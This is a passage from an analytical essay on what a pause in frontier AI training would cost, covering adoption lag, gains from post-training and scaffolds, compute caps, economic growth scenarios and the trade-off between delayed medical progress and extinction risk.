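Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's slightly older Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent. If a pause had begun in October 2025, people would have missed nearly all of this improvement, except what developers could have got out of the old models by other means. The improvement is the clearest evidence against the premise that newer models add little.

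Higher success rates can change a client's decision more sharply than the scores suggest. Suppose, with invented costs, that a freelancer charges $600, an AI attempt costs $20 and checking it costs $60. The client tries the AI first and hires the freelancer if it fails. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, the average project costs $665, which is $65 more than hiring the freelancer directly. The average falls to $554 at 21 percent and about $432 at 41.3 percent. Trying the AI first starts to save money at a success rate of about 13 percent, which the best agents passed at some point in that year. Low use is sensible until that point, after which it starts to become an adoption lag.

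The same index therefore supports the harvest argument better for a pause that begins now, because agents can do a large minority of these projects and hardly any client can have reorganised around an ability that is only weeks old. The summer's surveys covered how people used weaker models than the ones a pause would now freeze.

Programming shows a similar change, though the evidence is less certain. METR repeated its trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first study now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI than without it. The uncertainty range ran from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more. Many programmers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably hides some of the benefit. The programmers from the first study also had months of practice, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

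Epoch AI, a research group that evaluates models, has little adoption lag. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

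Epoch's staff know these models as well as almost anyone outside the companies that build them, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the shortfall. An 82 percent draft may still save an employee hours, which the test did not measure. Two Claude models also did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. The results are evidence against replacing Epoch's researchers with existing models, but much weaker evidence against using the models to help them more. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which matters for any firm that hopes to automate the checking as well.

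Unreliability is another limit that an average score can hide. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When a question counted only if the model answered it and its close variants correctly on every try, the average fell to 86 percent. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text.

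A business that processes 10,000 invoices cares about the lower number, because it has to find the ones with errors. If a job has ten steps and a model gets each right 97 percent of the time, independently, it completes the job correctly only 74 percent of the time. The exam exaggerates the problem for ordinary work, because its questions are based on ones that some model had already got wrong. But its results show why a manager who has seen an impressive demonstration might still have a good reason, other than inertia, to keep a person on the job.

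Low use therefore has different causes in different kinds of work. In customer support, even a very old model was worth installing, and most of the remaining shortfall is due to slow adoption. In freelance design and animation, nearly all of the shortfall in 2025 was due to the models' limitations, and perhaps half of it still is. Surveys of how many firms use AI can't show how much of the total shortfall is due to each cause.

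### A study that could separate the causes

An experiment could separate the effects of the model and the organisation of work by varying them independently. Researchers would recruit a few hundred similar workplaces, such as branches of insurers or clinics in a hospital chain, and randomly assign each an old model or a new one. Half of each group would also get money and specialists to redesign their work, connect their data and train their staff. The other half would get only the model. After two years the researchers would compare output per worker. The invented figures below illustrate possible results, with the old model in an unchanged workplace set at 100.

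| Main cause of low use | Old model, work unchanged | Old model, work redesigned | New model, work unchanged | New model, work redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | 100 | 120 | 102 | 123 |
| Inadequate models | 100 | 102 | 120 | 123 |
| Both, each blocking the other | 100 | 102 | 102 | 123 |

A pause would sacrifice little only in the case shown in the top row. Workplaces that redesign their work around the old model would in effect be going through a small pause, and their output over time would show how long the gains continue. In the bottom row, reorganisation and better models each look useless when tried alone. A government that saw firms getting little from each new model might conclude that a pause would sacrifice nothing, even though it would remove one of the two things those firms needed.

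Such a trial would be hard to run. Staff assigned the old model could use a newer one on their phones, AI developers would have to keep the old model available for two years, and few companies would volunteer to be limited to it. METR had trouble persuading even individual programmers to do some of their tasks without AI.

A cheaper study could take a random sample of the tasks that firms do not give to AI, weighted by what employers spend on them. Specialists would get a month, full access to the data and an existing model to complete each task to the employer's standard. Success would suggest that the firm had been slow to adopt AI, while failure would, in most cases, suggest that the model was inadequate. Repeating the exercise with a model from a year earlier would show how fast the range of tasks that models can do is growing. Epoch's test is a version of this for one unusual employer,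 but nobody has yet done it for a hospital, an insurer or a building firm.

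## How far an existing model can be improved without a new frontier training run

A specialist with a month to adapt an existing model to a firm's work could train it further or build better software around it, and neither requires frontier training. The more these methods can improve existing models, the less people would miss new ones during a pause.

### Ways to improve a trained model

An insurer could fine-tune a model on 20,000 past claims and the decisions its best assessors made, until the model's decisions come close to theirs. This works well for vocabulary, format and house rules, but the model can only imitate what the examples contain.

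Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts but no worked examples. In a common version, the model attempts the same problem 16 times and a program checks each answer. Suppose four are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the correct ones and less likely to produce answers like the wrong ones.

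Other methods do not change the model's parameters. A scaffold can give a model a calculator or a web browser, run the code it writes, and return any error messages so it can try again. Retrieval software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the user's request, so a model trained in 2026 could answer a question about the tax rules of 2028. A model can also reason for longer before it answers, by writing out more intermediate steps or making several attempts and choosing among them, though this uses more computation on every request.

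Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, mainly lowers costs. It can't raise the highest level of capability, because it requires a larger model that is already more capable than the smaller one.

### Compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measure improvements in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, because five extra points on a maths test may represent a very different improvement from five on a law test. They take a model trained with compute C and find its score with the improvement added. They then estimate C′, the training compute that a model of the same family would need to reach that score without the improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

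One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. It scored higher than GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, fine-tuning therefore helped as much as increasing the training compute more than 20-fold, and it used about 0.1 percent as much compute as the original training.

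Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, equivalent to more than five times the training compute, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1 percent of the original training compute, but the compute needed to run the improved models varied enormously. Prompting a model to reason step by step had a gain of more than 9 and used about ten times as much inference compute. Generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and having a second model pick the best had a gain of more than 26 and used 200 times as much. Davidson and colleagues used estimates that put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times that of GPT-3.5, so a gain of 10 is roughly the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, though only on the abilities tested.

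Measuring a technique by the extra training compute needed to match its benefit exaggerates the value of narrow techniques. If extra compute barely helps on some test, any technique that does help appears to have an enormous gain. Davidson and colleagues calculated that maths fine-tuning combined with a vote among many answers was equivalent to using 1.2 million times as much training compute, though they concede that some such figures look implausible. They ran no experiments of their own, and the developers whose results they used may have picked tests that suited their own methods. They also did not know how large the total gain would be if the techniques were combined.

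The biggest such improvement since then came from reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 on three maths and science tests, with a plausible range from 1 to 100. The extra training probably used less than 20 percent as much compute as the original training.

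Much of that gain requires extra computation on every request. In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares two Claude models, 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer is the older plus reasoning training. On hard school maths problems, the newer model scored 6 percentage points higher when both wrote answers of the same length. It gained another 28 points by reasoning at up to 30 times that length. Across three tests, longer reasoning accounted for 63 to 92 percent of the improvement. A pause would free chips, but a hospital that needs 30 times the computation per question would still use capacity that could have served other users.

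### Measurements with the base model held fixed

Changing only the scaffold can make a large difference to a model's score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the software problems in the SWE-bench Pro benchmark with a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent with Anthropic's own. Six leading models tested with the standard scaffold scored within 4.9 points of each other. On Terminal-Bench 2, where an agent works by typing commands, an automated search for a better scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7 to 77.0 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice between comparable frontier models.

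A pause, however, would deprive people of later models, which may be much better than the ones they have. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports results on a benchmark of software bugs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed between 33.6 and 53.6 percent of the bugs, depending on the scaffold. The later Claude Opus 4 fixed 73.2 percent in a scaffold where Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 49.0 percent, which put it almost 20 points ahead of the older model's best result. Some of that gap may be due to better post-training, which a permissive pause would still allow.

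Scaffolds also seem to help some models and tasks more than others. Claude Opus 4.8 scored from 69.8 to 92.3 percent across four scaffolds in *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long workflows in several languages, while the scores of the Chinese model GLM-5.1 varied by less than one point. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between scaffolds on 65 tasks that involved speeding up software, though the choice of model made a difference of up to 12.7 points. On 36 AI research tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), changing the scaffold moved no model's best-of-three score by more than 0.035. Perhaps an unsuitable scaffold does a lot of harm but a good one is only slightly better than a decent one, in which case firms that already have a decent scaffold can't expect to gain much by improving it.

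The best model available during a pause would have no stronger model to write scaffolds for it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), the small model GPT-5.4-mini improved its accuracy by 0.17 with scaffolds it wrote itself, and by considerably more with scaffolds written by stronger models.

The most striking evidence that post-training can improve an existing model comes from Cursor, a company that makes a programming assistant. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, trained it further on a large amount of code, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks that resembled its customers' work. The model's score on Cursor's own benchmark, drawn from its engineers' coding sessions, rose from 36.0 to 61.3 percent. This closed about nine tenths of the gap to GPT-5.4, the best model in the comparison, which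 scored 63.9 percent.

However, Cursor wrote that test and trained the model in the same scaffold it used for testing. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public benchmark of bugs in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7 percent, against 65.1 percent for Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's scaffold. But Moonshot reports 73.0 percent for Kimi K2.5 in its own tests. Most of the apparent gain on that benchmark may therefore come from how well the scaffold suited each model rather than from post-training.

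Cursor then improved the same Kimi model again. The result, Composer 2.5, reached 79.8 percent on the public benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model third on its index of coding agents. But in *Composer 2.5*, Cursor also says it is training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total compute, and expects a major improvement.

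### Where the gains run out

Reinforcement learning has diminishing returns. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours measuring them, mostly on maths problems. They fitted the share of problems that a model solves after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

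Here R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, reaching three quarters of the possible gain takes three times as much compute as reaching half, and reaching nine tenths takes nine times as much.

Better methods can raise the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 just by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. A larger starting model also had a higher ceiling, but nobody could train a larger one during a pause.

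The quality of pretraining also affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in chess, where varying both stages was practical. Small models were pretrained on human games and then rewarded for solving puzzles. Models with more pretraining solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and they improved faster as it continued. A language model trained on maths showed the same pattern. During a pause, later work would have to build on pretraining no better than that of the best existing model.

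The scoring method described above explains part of this dependence. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that a model most needs new ways of reasoning on exactly these problems, and argues that training in such cases needs some outside structure, such as a series of problems of increasing difficulty.

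Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes a model use its existing ones more reliably. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on 48,000 maths problems. Training usually increased the number of problems a model solved on its first attempt but reduced the number it solved within 1,024 attempts. This suggests that the models became more reliable on a slightly narrower range of problems. But on one planning task that Qwen rarely solved, its success rate rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on the first attempt and from 34 to 51 percent within 1,024. Cursor also found that average and best-of-several results improved together. The dispute hardly matters to a firm processing invoices, since it wants the right answer the first time and would pay for reliability alone.

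A more serious limit for business is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. A program can test code, but it cannot reliably score whether a letter to a bereaved customer is tactful or a merger is wise. *SARL* (2026) calls this a "bottleneck of verifiability". Epoch AI's comparison found essentially no gain from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks, and barely any on creative writing. If Slok is right that business depends mostly on judgement, post-training will be least effective on the work for which companies outside technology most need it. Developers are working on tasks that are harder to check, so the limit may move.

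Existing models would also become outdated, because their parameters contain nothing about laws, prices or software that appeared after training. Retrieval can supply a missing fact, but it helps less when a change affects everything the model does. If programmers adopt new conventions for a language, a model trained on the old ones may keep reverting to them throughout its code.

Further pretraining like Cursor's can update such habits. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP for one post-training run would cover about 520 billion tokens. That is only 3.5 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, but it is plenty for new statutes and software manuals. Updates can also damage old abilities. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on worked maths solutions, it got worse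 across the board outside maths. Ageing would hardly matter in a six-month pause, but after five years lawyers and programmers would probably notice it every day.

### A better substitute makes a weaker pause

Post-training makes existing models better substitutes for new ones by making them more capable, but a pause is meant to stop capability from rising. If researchers find another technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 10, a ban on large training runs won't stop them from getting results that would otherwise have required a run ten times as large, at least on some tasks.

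Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model for GPT-5, its flagship release. A limit on total training compute set at GPT-4.5's level would therefore have allowed GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that capability has risen two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among others, although reasoning training spread at the same time as other changes, such as more inference compute.

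A pause that allowed unlimited post-training would therefore probably slow progress without stopping it. Progress would also favour programming and maths, because they are easy to check and central to building AI. A research agent might improve much faster than an insurer's claims assistant. AI agents can already do some post-training. In *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), a better scaffold raised the average score of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 from 35.7 to 42.3 on a benchmark of post-training work, with no change to the underlying model. Amodei's worry that AI is speeding up its own development would also apply during such a pause.

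Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with precautions that start at a lower level of capability than the one people consider dangerous. If later improvements could help a model as much as ten times the training compute would, governments would have to pause frontier training while models were still at least a tenfold increase in compute away from the dangerous level. But an earlier pause would leave people with weaker models to rely on.

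A cap on post-training is a compromise, and how much improvement it permits depends on how much compute post-training needs. That amount has grown quickly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 chip-hours of post-training against 2.66 million of pretraining. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, reinforcement learning took 3.75 percent as much compute as pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. The Decoder reports that 85 percent of the compute budget for Cursor's Composer 2.5 went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If that budget includes the compute Moonshot used to create the original model, Cursor used almost six times as much to improve it. The table compares these figures with the yearly allowance in Guthmann's thought experiment, which is one hundredth of the original compute.

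| Model | Post-training as a share of the original training compute | Time needed to build up enough allowance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.19 percent | About ten weeks |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75 percent | Nearly four years |
| Composer 2.5 | About 570 percent, if the budget includes Moonshot's training | About 570 years |

MIRI's cap of 10²³ FLOP for a single run would have a similar effect. By MIRI's count, DeepSeek-R1 took at least 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 3.75 percent of that is 1.5 × 10²³, one and a half times the cap. Caps of this size would let an insurer teach a model its claims procedure but would stop developers from repeating Cursor's work. These caps are sensible because the uses that need little compute serve ordinary firms, while those that need a lot raise capability most.

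A regulator couldn't assume, though, that a small training run would have only narrow effects. The same maths training changed the performance of Cheng and colleagues' two models in opposite directions on many unrelated tasks. Developers will also get more from the same allowance if methods become more efficient.

Banning all post-training would limit capability gains further, but would not stop them. The 9.5 points that Claude Opus 4.5 gained from a different scaffold required no training, and neither do retrieval or longer answers. A ban would also remove some of the benefit of scaffolds. In *Humains-Junior* (2025), a scaffold alone raised a small model's factual accuracy by 3.5 percentage points and fine-tuning alone did not raise it, but the two together raised it by 17.7 points. Experiments in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) also showed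 that training a model to imitate a scaffold's work does not always provide the scaffold's benefits.

Under a total ban, firms would lose distillation and the easiest way to keep models up to date. Developers also could not train out dangerous behaviour they discovered after the pause began. A government that cared only about safety would have reason to permit at least that much post-training.

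## What is lost when capability stops rising

Under almost any rules on post-training, existing models would improve more slowly during a pause than new ones would have. How much people would lose depends on how many of them use AI and how much more the new models could have done for them.

### A formula for the yearly cost

The cost of a pause in a given year is the value people would have realised from AI with continued training, minus the value they realise from existing models. Realised value is adoption share times potential value, as in the earlier discussion of Nardo's adaptive limit. If adoption is the same with or without a pause, then

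cost = s × (V − F)

where s is the adoption share, V is the potential value of the newest models if training continues, and F is the potential value of existing models.

In an example with invented numbers, adoption rises from 20 percent at the start of the pause to 77 percent five years later. F stays at 100, while V starts at 100 and would grow by 30 percent a year.

If firms can benefit from each new model as soon as it comes out, the loss from a pause begins in year 1. If they instead need three years to test a model and build it into their work, they lose nothing until year 4, because in year 3 they would have been using a model from the year the pause began even without the pause.

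| Year | Adoption | V | Loss, drop-in upgrades | Same, with post-training | Loss, three-year-old models | Same, with post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 130 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 42% | 169 | 29 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 55% | 220 | 66 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 67% | 286 | 124 | 93 | 20 | 13 |
| 5 | 77% | 371 | 209 | 162 | 53 | 37 |

The post-training columns assume that developers make existing models 10 percent more valuable each year and slow firms also take three years to adopt the improved versions.

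Without post-training, the value people get from existing models still rises from 20 to 77 during these five years, because adoption keeps growing. But if upgrades are drop-in, the value in year 5 could have been 286 without the pause. People living through the pause might well miss this loss, because they would see AI becoming more useful every year.

In the slow case, the losses from a three-year pause would appear only after it ended. If training resumed in year 3, firms would still lack the models that developers would have trained in years 1 and 2, and the losses of 20 and 53 would follow. A government that judged the policy by its first three years would badly underestimate those losses.

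### Why the drop-in share decides the result

A real economy lies between these two cases. If a share d of AI's value comes through drop-in upgrades and the rest through three-year-old models, the loss in year 5 is 209d + 53(1 − d). The loss is 131 when d is 0.5, and it rises by about 16 for each 0.1 increase in d. Post-training gains of 10 percent a year reduce the loss by at most 47, about as much as lowering the drop-in share from 100 to 70 percent.

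The losses also depend on the growth rate. If V grew by 60 percent a year, the year-5 losses without post-training would be 730 with drop-in upgrades and 120 with three-year-old models. The ratio between the two cases would rise from about four to six, so the speed at which people could have adopted better models matters more when models would have improved faster.

Part of an upgrade's value can be drop-in while the rest arrives slowly. A hospital could start using a better model for dictated notes right away, but might need years before it trusted the same model to read scans. The drop-in share therefore has to be measured as a share of value, not as the share of firms that can switch models quickly.

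Nobody has measured this share. Slok's view that mainstream companies don't need the latest model suggests it is low, while the jump in scores on freelance projects suggests it is high, at least for clients who can hand over a whole job and judge the result. Connecting models to a firm's records and software is much of what makes upgrades slow today, so the share may also rise as models get better at doing this themselves.

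The formula also assumes that a pause leaves adoption unchanged. If better models would have led more firms to start using AI, the loss is larger. If adoption reached only 60 percent in year 5 of the pause instead of 77 percent, existing models would deliver 60, and the loss would be 226 with drop-in upgrades and 70 with three-year-old models.

### A freeze calculated from measured inputs

The model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's own institute, has nearly the same structure as this formula. It multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, the share of those tasks on which people use it, and the productivity gain when they do. The second of these is adoption, and the product of the other two is potential value.

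The paper estimates that in mid-2026 AI can affect 14 percent of tasks, people use it on 10 percent of those, and the gain per task is about 42 percent. In its "substantial" scenario, these figures rise to 30, 40 and 57 percent by the start of 2030. The paper also has a "modest" and an "extreme" scenario, but none in which capability stops rising. Its inputs are enough to calculate that case, by letting adoption rise as in each scenario while holding the share of tasks AI can affect and the gain per task at their mid-2026 values.

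| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Implied yearly growth in potential value | Share of the productivity gain that existing models would still deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | 11% | 70% |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | 34% | 36% |
| Extreme | 32.4% higher | 70% | 16% |

The invented growth rate of 30 percent a year is close to the substantial scenario. If GDP moved in proportion to the productivity gain, AI would add about 3 percent to GDP by 2030 with a freeze in mid-2026, instead of 8.3 percent.

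The 14 percent probably understates what existing models could do, because it is based on tasks for which people already made significant use of Claude in late 2025 and counts tasks with little use as zero. A reach of 20 percent, at the low end of what an earlier study rated as feasible, would raise the surviving share in the substantial scenario from 36 to 52 percent.

Korinek and colleagues also apply the same adoption share to tasks AI has only just become able to do as to older ones, which in effect treats every improvement as a drop-in upgrade. If firms used three-year-old models, then at the start of 2030 they would be using models from early 2027, and a freeze in mid-2026 would have set them back by only half a year of progress. But the paper also leaves out robots and any feedback from AI research to AI capability, and both could increase the losses from a freeze.

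The paper also shows that lower GDP need not leave everyone worse off. In the extreme scenario, total labour income in 2030 is only 0.5 percent higher than without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. Wages in office and professional work are 11.5 percent lower, wages in all other work are 34 percent higher, and nearly 18 percent of office and professional workers are unemployed. A pause that prevented this would mostly cost investors, along with electricians and others whose wages would have risen. Many office and professional workers, such as accountants, would be better off, at least until 2030.

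### What the larger and smaller estimates assume

Other published estimates of AI's effect on growth differ enormously. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace workers and researchers and make copies of themselves. Output in Agent World is

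Y = K^α × [A × (L + ωN)]^(1 − α)

where K is capital, A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents and ω is how much work an agent does compared with a person. The exponent α, capital's share of output, is 0.35. In Tool World, N is zero, so growth depends on the human population and on how fast human researchers find ideas with AI's help. In Agent World, N can grow as fast as people can pay for computing power.

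Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different assumptions. On average, Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster, and by 2045 its economy was about 3.6 times as large (rounded to three in the report's summary). A few extreme simulations raise the 3.6 average. Compounded over twenty years, a gap of 3.8 points would make an economy only about twice as large, and the median gap of 2.6 points would make it about two thirds larger. The most influential assumption, how many agents a unit of computing power can support, varies by a factor of 1,000 across the simulations because there is no direct evidence for it.

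Tool World is a poor stand-in for a pause. It excludes autonomous agents, but existing models already work as agents and would continue to. It also lets AI raise output only by helping researchers, so it leaves out gains like the 15 percent among customer-support staff. That is partly why Tool World is just 3 percent richer in 2045 than an economy without AI. Agent World has no safety failures and no explicit limit on electricity. Because of these omissions in both worlds, the 3.8 points probably overstate what people would lose by keeping existing models and giving up new ones.

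Sytsma also estimates the value of bringing forward by one year the date when agents can start copying themselves. The median is 60 percent of a year's GDP, with 5 percent of simulations below 20 percent and 5 percent above 380 percent. The calculation shifts the whole economy's growth by a year, including growth that has nothing to do with AI, so the estimate can't be used directly as the cost of a one-year pause. The same method would show a gain of about 20 percent of GDP for an economy growing at a steady 2 percent with no AI agents, so about a third of the median is not a cost of delaying AI.

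The growth figures in *AI 2040* are far higher, even though Plan A is meant to slow AI down. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Kokotajlo discuss a scenario in which GDP is growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and governments then limit growth to roughly one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. Kokotajlo reasons that an AI as good as a top human expert at nearly every profession amounts to an extra population of workers, which can double once or twice a year as factories make more chips and robots. Once that population outnumbers people, the whole economy grows at about the same rate. A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor finds the figures high and guesses 30 to 60 percent a year.

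These rates depend on AI that doesn't exist yet. *AI 2040* includes a stricter "Plan S", which lets people use existing AIs but bans creating new ones. However, governments in the scenario face that choice in 2028 or 2029, when the existing models are newer than today's. Kokotajlo guesses that even after a complete halt today, the next twenty years would bring a transformation as large as the internet's. This is the closest thing to a published estimate of the effects of a freeze at today's capability, but it isn't based on a forecasting model.

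An internet-sized transformation could be hard to see in the growth figures. Charles Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* (Journal of Economic Perspectives, 2026) that American growth has stayed at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and computers. If existing models did as much as the internet, they might help to keep growth at that rate. A freeze would then give up nearly all of Plan A's gains, though people would hardly notice the loss if they compared it with ordinary growth.

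Jones thinks AI could well raise growth, but "weak links" will slow it down. Many kinds of production need a chain of tasks, and the slowest one limits the rest. If AI designed a bridge in a minute, the builders would still need months to pour the concrete. On the blog Conversable Economist, the journal's managing editor describes one of Jones's illustrations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent. GDP would double if everyone freed from desk work could do the remaining tasks equally well, so the illustration must assume that most of them can't.

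A gain of 19 percent spread evenly over twenty years is a little under one percentage point of growth a year. A five-year pause would therefore lower GDP by at most about 4 percent by its end, even if existing models contributed nothing in the meantime. This is the most favourable of these estimates for the harvest argument. But Jones also co-wrote the Anthropic Institute paper, whose extreme scenario gives a 32 percent gain by 2030 from automating less than half of cognitive work. That figure is higher partly because investors in the scenario build up 56 percent more capital.

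Forecasters mostly expect something nearer the modest end. In a survey published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Tetlock and co-authors (2026) asked economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public about US economic growth. The median respondent in each group expected 2.5 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent in typical official and private medium-run forecasts. If that entire difference came from AI better than today's, a pause would lower annual growth by half a percentage point.

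None of these researchers set out to estimate the economic cost of a pause. Sytsma asked what autonomy is worth, the AI Futures Project asked how governments could reach superintelligence safely, and Jones asked how much automation can do while other tasks remain slow. Estimating that cost would require modeling an economy in which capability stays at today's level while adoption, post-training and chip supply keep changing, and comparing it with the same economy under continued training.

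### Discoveries that need a better model

Some results can't be partly achieved. If existing models can't find a proof or a drug, their potential value for that purpose is zero, however many people use them.

Suppose no existing model can prove a certain theorem, but a model trained two years from now could. A pause would delay the proof by as long as it delayed that model.

Existing models could still prove theorems within their reach during a pause. The pause would delay only the results that need more capable models, and nobody can list those in advance. These results would not necessarily be lost for good, since people might find some unaided and later models could find others when training resumed.

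Delaying medical progress leads to deaths that could have been prevented. Kelsey Piper puts the number of deaths at 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year. If five years of continued progress would have let doctors prevent 1 percent of deaths in the fifth year, a pause would lead to about 550,000 more deaths in that year alone, however small its effect on GDP. Conversable Economist suggests that AI research could give people now alive several more decades of healthy life, and that such gains might matter more than economic growth.

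This loss is barely visible in the growth models. Even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises the stock of ideas by just 0.6 percent by 2030, because research still has to wait for physical work and new ideas take time to add up. This small gain and the length of clinical trials both weaken Piper's case for the next few years. Over twenty years such delays matter much less, and an early discovery could save a great many people.

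Existing models, and the specialised medical models that MIRI would exempt, could still speed up some of this research. The only medical progress lost in a pause would therefore be the part that needs more capable general-purpose models, though that includes most of what Piper hopes for.

### Weighing the loss against extinction risk

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) examines how much risk such gains would justify. In its model, AI makes people richer faster but carries a chance of human extinction, and society decides when to stop. The acceptable risk depends heavily on how much extra consumption is worth to people who are already rich. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the gains can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being approaches a ceiling as people get richer, society should be much more cautious, even if AI could make consumption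 infinite.

A simplified version with a single gamble shows why. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's, and let a year of life at today's consumption be worth 6 units of well-being. Without a ceiling on well-being, a year is worth 6 + ln c. With a ceiling of 7, it is worth 7 − 1/c. People should accept a chance p of extinction only if (1 − p) times the new value of a year is at least 6.

| What AI brings if all goes well | Highest acceptable risk, no ceiling | Highest acceptable risk, with a ceiling |
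|---|---|---|
| Consumption 3.6 times as high, as in RAND's average | 18% | 11% |
| Consumption 100 times as high | 43% | 14% |
| Twice as many years of life, same consumption | 50% | 50% |

If the benefit people get from consumption has a ceiling, raising consumption from 3.6 times today's level to 100 times hardly changes how much risk is worth accepting. Longer life changes it a great deal, because extra years don't lose value the way extra purchases do. Jones also finds in the full model that large reductions in mortality can justify substantial risks even for cautious people. Piper's argument about cures is therefore a much stronger objection to stopping AI than any of the growth forecasts.

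These thresholds apply to a choice between taking the gamble and giving up the gains for ever. A pause only postpones the gains, so it can be worthwhile even if it reduces the risk by much less. On the most generous assumption about AI, new models would end all deaths as soon as they arrived. A one-year delay would then lead to about 55 million deaths, equal to 0.7 percent of the people now alive. The delay would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.7 percentage points. If new models would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of 0.07 points would be enough. For people who also value future generations, an even smaller reduction would justify the delay.

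Sytsma uses a different method and also finds a fairly low threshold. Giving up autonomous agents until 2045 would be worthwhile if the safety benefits were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much society dislikes risk. The calculation ignores everything after 2045, when Agent World's lead would keep growing and there would also be more for a catastrophe to destroy.

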